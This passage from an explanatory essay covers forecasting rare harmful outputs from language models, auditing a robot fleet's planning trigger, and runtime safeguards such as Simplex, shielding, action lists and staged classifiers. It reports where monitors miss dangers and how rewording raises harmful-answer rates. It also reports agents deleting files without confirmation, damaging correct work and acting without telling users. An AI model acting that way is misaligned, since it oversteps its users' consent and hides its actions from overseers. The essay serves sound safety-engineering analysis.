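Researchers have used extreme value theory in a similar way to forecast rare failures of language models. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request 999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces an unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*, p. Developers can measure p even for a query that got a safe answer the first time they tried it.

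The method converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line to them:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory predicts that the far end of many distributions will be nearly straight when plotted this way. To forecast the score of the riskiest of n queries, the developers set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for ψ.

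Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a score of −1.5, which means an elicitation probability of 1.1%. If the line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of 6.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 a probability of 19%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries would therefore expect a much more dangerous one after release.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They calculated how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each query. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the combinations of sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Some of the remaining forecasts were far off, so the average error was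 a factor of about 50.

Underestimates matter most for safety, and the straight-line method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, did so 72% of the time. When forecasting how many queries would exceed a given level of risk, the simpler method was off by an average factor of several thousand, compared with about six for the straight-line method. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of rare dangers based on the distribution of ordinary cases, including the normal model used for the fleet's trigger scores.

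The forecasts reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, because the researchers chose sizes they could still check directly. They expect the method to work for billions of queries but haven't shown that it does. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so their results don't cover *distribution shift*, in which the kinds of query change after release. This can happen when attackers adapt to a model's defences or ordinary users find new uses for it. Moving the fleet's robots from warehouses to streets would also be a distribution shift.

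### Measuring the risk of one query

The straight-line method needs an elicitation probability for every query, and a small probability takes many samples to measure. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by calculating the probability of one fixed answer, which leaves out every other answer that gives the same harmful information.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate the probability of harmful answers from fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling and took 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate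 a probability of around one in 10,000.

A single safe answer is weak evidence that a model will always answer safely. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered only 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it gave its most likely response. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each query, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries.

Small changes in wording also made a large difference. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million. Among 25 rewordings with roughly the same meaning, the highest estimate was 19%. If a robot's fast policy is similarly sensitive, its behaviour in one test scene may be a poor guide to its behaviour in an almost identical scene.

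Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the highest risk among queries they had set aside. Their predictions were good, but their test was easier than that of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues randomly split a set of reworded queries, using 30% for measurement and 70% for checking, so most queries in the second group probably had close variants in the first. The second group was also only a little more than twice as large as the first. The method needs access to the model's internals and depends on an automated judge that can miss harmful answers.

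### From rare outputs to missed dangers

Both studies estimate how often a model produces a rare output that a judge can recognise. But a missed danger occurs only when the fast policy chooses an action, the trigger score is low, and the surroundings turn that action into a catastrophe. Neither study tests whether its method can predict that combination.

Elicitation probabilities are also hard to measure for a fast policy like the one in LeCun's design, because it always chooses the same action in the same state. Repeating a decision would give a probability of either 0 or 1, so engineers would have to vary the surroundings, for example by changing where people stand and how fast they move. That would require a simulator, with all the assumptions described earlier.

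Engineers could instead estimate how many dangers the trigger misses from the trigger scores of those the planner caught. If caught dangers become steadily rarer toward the threshold, engineers could extend that curve below it. But the fleet has little data for this. In five years it would meet about 50 dangers, and in the normal model only about four would score less than one standard deviation above the threshold.

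The curve would also leave out most familiar dangers, whose trigger scores are distributed like those of safe decisions. If 5% of the fleet's dangers were familiar and the threshold stayed the same, the true miss rate would be about 4.7%, but a curve fitted to the other dangers would give an estimate of about 1%. The planner would probably catch at most one familiar danger in five years, so the engineers would have almost no sign of them.

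### Checking decisions that the trigger skipped

An operator can run the planner on a random sample of the decisions that the trigger left to the fast policy, and compare the planner's choices with what the robot did. The planner can run later, on recordings, so the check doesn't delay the robot. The check also uses real situations, in proportion to how often the robot meets them, which no simulator can guarantee.

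At a call rate of 25%, the fleet skips planning on 7.5 billion decisions a year. Checking 1% of them would take 75 million planning calls and cost $750,000, or 3% of the planning bill. With a 1% miss rate, the fleet misses about one danger every ten years, so a 1% audit would include one about every thousand years.

The audit would find other things much more often. The first two frequencies in this table are invented, and the third follows from the fleet's miss rate.

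| What the audit finds | Frequency among skipped decisions | Expected number in a year of audits |
|---|---|---|
| The planner would have chosen a clearly different action | 1 in 1,000 | 75,000 |
| The planner wrongly predicts a catastrophe | 1 in 100 million | 0.75 |
| A missed danger | 1 in 75 billion | 0.001 |

If the audit reported a missed danger, the report would almost certainly be an error by the planner, since false reports would outnumber real ones 750 to 1. A year without any such report would prove very little, because by the rule of three it would still be compatible with 300 missed dangers a year, thirty times as many as the fleet encounters.

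Auditing every decision made without planning would cost $75 million a year and find a missed danger about once a decade. But a missed danger causes a catastrophe, so someone would probably already have noticed it without the audit. For the same money, the fleet could plan at every decision and prevent most of these catastrophes.

Engineers could also concentrate the audit on decisions just below the threshold, where missed dangers are more common in the normal model. The same 75 million checks would then include a missed danger about once every 160 years. An audit like this would still be far too slow to measure the miss rate, and it would neglect familiar dangers with very low scores. At least part of the audit should therefore cover skipped decisions of every score.

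### What ordinary disagreements can show

The 75,000 ordinary disagreements are the useful part of the audit. Most would be harmless, such as passing a pillar on the left instead of the right, but together they show how closely the fast policy's choices match the planner's in cases where the trigger wouldn't call for planning.

Audit disagreements can reveal a bad update quickly. A day's audit covers about 205,000 decisions and would normally find about 205 disagreements. If retraining doubled the rate, the next day's audit would find about 410, far more than chance could explain. The engineers could then restore the old policy or lower the threshold while they investigated. They would know that something had changed without waiting for a catastrophe, though not whether the update had made catastrophes more likely.

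Engineers can also compare how often disagreements occur at different trigger scores. If the score works as intended, disagreements should be rare at the lowest scores and more common near the threshold. If they are equally common at all scores, the score doesn't predict which actions planning would change.

Engineers could extrapolate from the most serious disagreements to catastrophes. For each audited decision, the planner can predict how close the fast policy's action would bring a pan of boiling water to the nearest person. Missed dangers occur once in 75 billion skipped decisions, and a year's audit covers 75 million, so engineers would have to extrapolate three orders of magnitude beyond the data. Jones and colleagues extrapolated about that far with language models. Nobody in the studies described here has tried it with a planner's predictions, and it would work only if the closest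 approaches and the catastrophes had the same causes.

### Mistakes that the planner shares

This kind of audit compares the fast policy with the planner, so it can't reveal mistakes they both make. If the planner uses the same description of the scene as the fast policy, it may miss the same glass door, and the audit will then record agreement. Checking more decisions won't help, because the planner will approve the same mistake every time.

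Such mistakes are especially likely if the fast policy was trained to copy the planner. Further training will usually make the two disagree less often, whether the planner's choices are good or bad. An operator might see the disagreement rate fall from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 and conclude that it is safe to raise the threshold. But if the planner chooses to drive into glass doors, the fast policy may have learned to do the same more consistently.

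The same limit applies to dangers that engineers find by running the planner in a simulator or searching its logs. Engineers can discover the planner's mistakes only by comparing its predictions with something that doesn't depend on the same description of the scene, such as a sensor that detects glass or a person who watches the recording.

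## Designs that depend less on one threshold

The fleet's engineers may never be able to show that their trigger misses only 1% of dangers, but they can design the robots to depend less on it. They could have the robots check every action against a constraint that takes little compute, always plan before certain kinds of action, or use more than one trigger score. They could also limit the damage a robot can do.

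### Checking every action against a constraint

The *Simplex architecture* is a long-established control-engineering design for machines whose main controller nobody can prove safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: the unproven high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor tests whether the machine is about to break a safety condition. It doesn't measure the main controller's uncertainty, so the check is the same however confident that controller is. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating "capability" from "authority", because the learned controller proposes an action and the check determines whether the machine carries it out.

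F-16 fighter jets carry a system of this kind, Auto GCAS, which prevents crashes into the ground. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), its safe controller is a single fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. AFRL claims that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground.

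*Shielding* applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct a shield in three steps:

1. Engineers write the safety rule in formal logic and supply a coarse model of how the surroundings can respond to each action.
2. An algorithm treats the problem as a game against the surroundings and finds every state from which the agent can always avoid breaking the rule.
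3. At each decision, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another of those states.

Under the third step, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge. In one experiment, a simulated car had to learn to drive round a block without hitting the walls. A car with a shield, which took two seconds to compute, never crashed, while a car without one was still crashing at the end of training.

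Such checks need little computation. *AgentSpec* (2025), which enforces written rules on AI agents, took 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate its rules, while the agents' runs averaged 10 to 25 seconds. If each check cost a thousandth of a cent, checking all 10 billion of the fleet's yearly decisions would cost $100,000.

The larger drawback is usually lost performance. In the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently after a switch (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). Engineers also have to prove in advance that this controller is safe, although *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof.

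A shield also needs a model of its surroundings. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learned such a model from samples in three simulated environments. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed their safety target when samples were few. Shields that allowed for the worst probabilities consistent with the data met the target but reduced the reward, and with very few samples the researchers sometimes couldn't build such a shield.

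Sampling alone can't prove that an event is impossible. One version of the method therefore assumes that every possible event has at least a stated minimum probability. If that minimum were one in a billion, each combination of state and action would need about three billion samples, by the rule of three.

### When the constraint leaves out the danger

Auto GCAS protects against collisions with the ground but not with other aircraft. AFRL still described a version that handles both as "near transition" when the original had saved ten aircraft.

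A shield has a similar gap if its model is wrong. Alshiekh's team designed the game so that the agent wins automatically if the surroundings do something the model rules out. This is reasonable because no shield can guarantee safety in a world it doesn't model. But it also means the shield then stops restricting the agent, perhaps just when the agent most needs protection. The fleet could instead treat such an event as a reason to plan or stop.

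Suppose, with invented numbers, that a constraint that takes little compute covers eight of the fleet's ten yearly dangers and blocks 99% of those. About 2.1 dangers a year remain, so the trigger can miss 8.7% of them and the fleet will still meet its budget of 0.2 catastrophes a year. If the remaining dangers' scores are distributed as before, the fleet can use a threshold that triggers planning on about 5% of decisions instead of 25%. But if the constraint covers only five of the ten dangers, that threshold will lead to almost 0.5 catastrophes a year.

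The designers have therefore replaced an uncertain miss rate with an uncertain estimate of how well the constraints cover the possible dangers. This is still an improvement, because people can read a written constraint and look for dangers it leaves out, which they can't do with a trigger score. Like the trigger, the check can't catch a danger that the robot's sensors miss.

### Always planning before certain actions

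Designers can require planning before listed kinds of action, whatever the trigger score. A list can catch familiar dangers that an uncertainty score misses. For example, designers could require a robot to plan every time it carries boiling water past a person, even when the kitchen looks normal.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) does something similar for an agent that uses a web browser and writes code, but with the user's approval in place of the planner. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Scrolling never is, so the agent doesn't ask. Clicking a button may be, so a language model judges whether to ask the user.

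For the fleet, suppose the list covers 2% of decisions and six of the ten dangers it faces each year. The trigger then handles only the other four, and can miss 2.5% of them. The fleet would plan on about 15% of the unlisted decisions, and its total planning costs would fall from $25 million to about $17 million. If the list covers mostly safe actions, it only raises costs.

Most lists start with actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes more than 20 default rules for a system that checks a programming agent's actions. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources and bypassing review.

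Auto mode also has a list of tools that can be used unchecked because they can't change anything, such as file searches. Edits within the user's project skip the check too, because the user can review them later. Everything else goes to a classifier. This is a better default than checking only a list of dangerous actions, because an action that someone forgets to list still gets checked, even if the check turns out to be unnecessary.

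### What a list leaves out

A list of safe actions can also be too broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which in practice permits almost anything. Auto mode suspends users' rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, but Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

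Some actions are dangerous only in context. A robot can safely roll forward in an empty corridor, but doing so at the top of a staircase could kill someone below. If "roll forward" were on the list, the robot would plan almost constantly, while a narrower entry such as "roll forward near stairs" works only if the robot detects the stairs. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later in a task, so the agent may not know the action's full consequences when taking it.

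Leaving the judgement to the agent isn't a reliable alternative. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash obeyed an instruction to delete every file in a documents folder without warning the user or asking for confirmation. An enforced check does better. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) measured how often agents damaged correct work after being falsely accused of mistakes. A gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again reduced this over-correction by about 72%.

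If a person does the checking, frequent requests can make the checks less reliable. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. In the fleet example, this means the planner failure rate rises from 83% to 95%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but designers clearly can't assume that a person will read every request carefully when many approvals are mandatory.

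### Using trigger scores in stages

A cheap score can select decisions for a more expensive score, which then selects decisions for the planner. Suppose the first score is nearly free, forwards 25% of decisions and misses 1% of dangers. The second costs a tenth of a cent, forwards 5% of the decisions it receives and misses 1% of the dangers among them. A planning call still costs one cent.

If the two scores' errors are independent, the planner handles 0.25 × 0.05, or 1.25%, of decisions. The cost per decision is 0.25 × $0.001 + 0.0125 × $0.01, or about $0.0004. The miss rate is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, because both scores must flag a danger for it to reach the planner.

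Engineers may instead measure the second score on all decisions, find the same rates of 5% and 1%, and assume that the two scores' errors are independent. The last column shows the results if the errors actually overlap completely.

| | First score only | Both scores, independent errors | Both scores, complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions planned | 25% | 1.25% | 5% |
| Cost per decision | $0.0025 | $0.0004 | $0.00075 |
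| Yearly cost for the fleet | $25 million | $3.8 million | $7.5 million |
| Miss rate | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Expected catastrophes a year | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

When both scores give false alarms on the same safe decisions, the second score removes fewer of them, so the system plans more often. Overlap helps safety, though, because the second score adds no new misses when both scores miss the same dangers. By contrast, correlation did harm for the robot with three chances to stop before hitting a person, because any one alarm would have been enough to stop it.

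The two kinds of overlap can also occur separately. If the scores share their false alarms but miss different dangers, the fleet pays $7.5 million and still misses 2%.

If the scores' errors are independent, the fleet exceeds its budget of 0.2 catastrophes a year. Bringing the overall miss rate back to 1% would require each score to have a miss rate of only about 0.5%. In the normal model, the fleet would then plan on about 2.7% of decisions, at a cost of $6.1 million a year, which is still less than a quarter of the original bill.

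A second score can't catch a danger that the first one has filtered out. If the first score uses the fast policy's description of the scene, the coupling lemma applies, so closed glass doors will reach the second score no more often than open doorways.

### Staged checks in use at Anthropic

Anthropic uses staged classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version, which was not staged, required 23.7% more computation and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations.

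Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe its replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, screens every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges and the system refused 0.05%. The system needed about one-fortieth of the computation of running one large classifier on every exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it added about 1% to computation.

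The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests a larger improvement than a closer comparison does. When Cunningham's team compared several systems on production traffic, the older design refused 0.073%, and an intermediate two-stage version refused only 0.036%. The savings in computation are more convincing. In the intermediate version, a small language model screened every exchange and accounted for about 77% of the computation, while only a tenth of exchanges went on to the second stage. The probe needs much less computation because it reuses calculations that the main model has already done.

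The researchers also found that, on attempted attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores.

However, they set the main thresholds in their comparisons to give a chosen refusal rate, usually 0.1% on a public set of conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. That order suits a product that has to avoid annoying its users, but it is the reverse of starting from a maximum acceptable miss rate.

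Adding a second stage can reduce false alarms but increase misses, as it did in Claude Code's auto mode. A fast filter blocks or allows each action, and the same model then reasons at length about anything the filter blocked. On 10,000 ordinary actions, the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% because it allowed about 11% of the dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

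With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The engineers found that in most of the misses they examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

### Making a miss less costly

The designs so far try to catch more dangers, but limiting the loss works even if nobody notices the danger. A robot that moves slowly, carries boiling water only in a locked container and has a padded front will do less damage when it drives into a glass door. For a software agent, the equivalent might be a spending cap or an account without permission to delete anything.

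If such limits reduced the average damage per catastrophe from $120 million to $6.5 million, the fleet's best call rate under Chow's rule would fall from 25% to 5%. Expected catastrophes would rise from 0.2 to 0.97 a year, but the yearly damage would fall from about $24 million to $6.3 million. A regulator who counts catastrophes, not their size, would still object, and would be right to if each one could kill somebody.

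Companies already use some of these limits. *Magentic-UI* runs its browser and code in isolated containers and asks the user before visiting a website that isn't on an approved list. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Gusto, a software company, restricts its agents' permissions before auto mode evaluates any action. The main drawback is that the agent can do less. Anthropic describes isolation as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

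*Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of anything an agent is about to overwrite or delete, so that a user can restore it. A saved copy can't recall an email or reverse a change on another company's system. It also helps only if someone knows that something needs restoring. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), some agents acted more often when the action was reversible. In one test, most of the agents that went ahead told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

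Limits on individual losses can also fail when many systems make the same mistake. For example, 10,000 agents with the same fault could lose $10 million even with a cap of $1,000 per agent. Operators therefore also need a cap on total losses.

A *safe stop* limits how long a failure can continue. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control back to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. But only blocked actions count towards these limits, so dangerous actions that the classifier misses never trigger a stop. Stopping can also do harm, as with the car on a motorway. A robot needs a stopping procedure suited to where it is, and engineers have to test that procedure as carefully as the planner.

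### Rules for changing the threshold

Even with these protections, someone will eventually propose raising the threshold to save money. Three rules would make a bad increase harder to approve. They are proposals based on the calculations above, not an existing standard.

**A written miss budget.** Before choosing a threshold, the operator would record the miss budget, along with the base rate and planner failure rate it assumes. Whoever bears the risk, or a regulator acting for them, should have a say in setting the budget. Recording it first prevents the operator from deciding how much planning it is willing to run and then calling the resulting miss rate acceptable.

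**A minimum call rate** would stop a series of small cuts, or a trigger that learns to avoid planning, from reducing planning almost to nothing. With a minimum of 15%, the fleet's manager could not have halved the rate even once, from 25% to 12.5%. There should be no maximum, because the fleet needs to plan more in a snowstorm. A fleet could meet the minimum by planning at random, so the operator would also have to show that the trigger still chooses when to plan better than chance would.

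Each proposal to raise the threshold would give a reason, such as a safer fast policy or measurable harm from delay, along with the expected number of extra misses and the finding that would reverse the change. A lack of accidents so far wouldn't be a sufficient reason. The rule should also cover indirect increases, such as retraining that lowers every trigger score while the threshold stays the same.

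Anthropic, for example, gave reasons when it changed Claude Code in August 2026. On 7 August it announced that auto mode would become the default for several subscriptions a week later, replacing most requests for approval, and it published its test results with the announcement. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands used in the study of human testers. The company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

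Anthropic also stopped charging those subscribers for the classifier's computation, which removes one reason to switch the check off. The evidence supports the change for an average user, but it comes from a comparison with careless human approval, not with a stated number of tolerable failures. The test commands were also obviously dangerous and easy to produce in quantity, so the fleet's operator couldn't use a similar study to estimate how many unfamiliar catastrophes a new threshold would miss.
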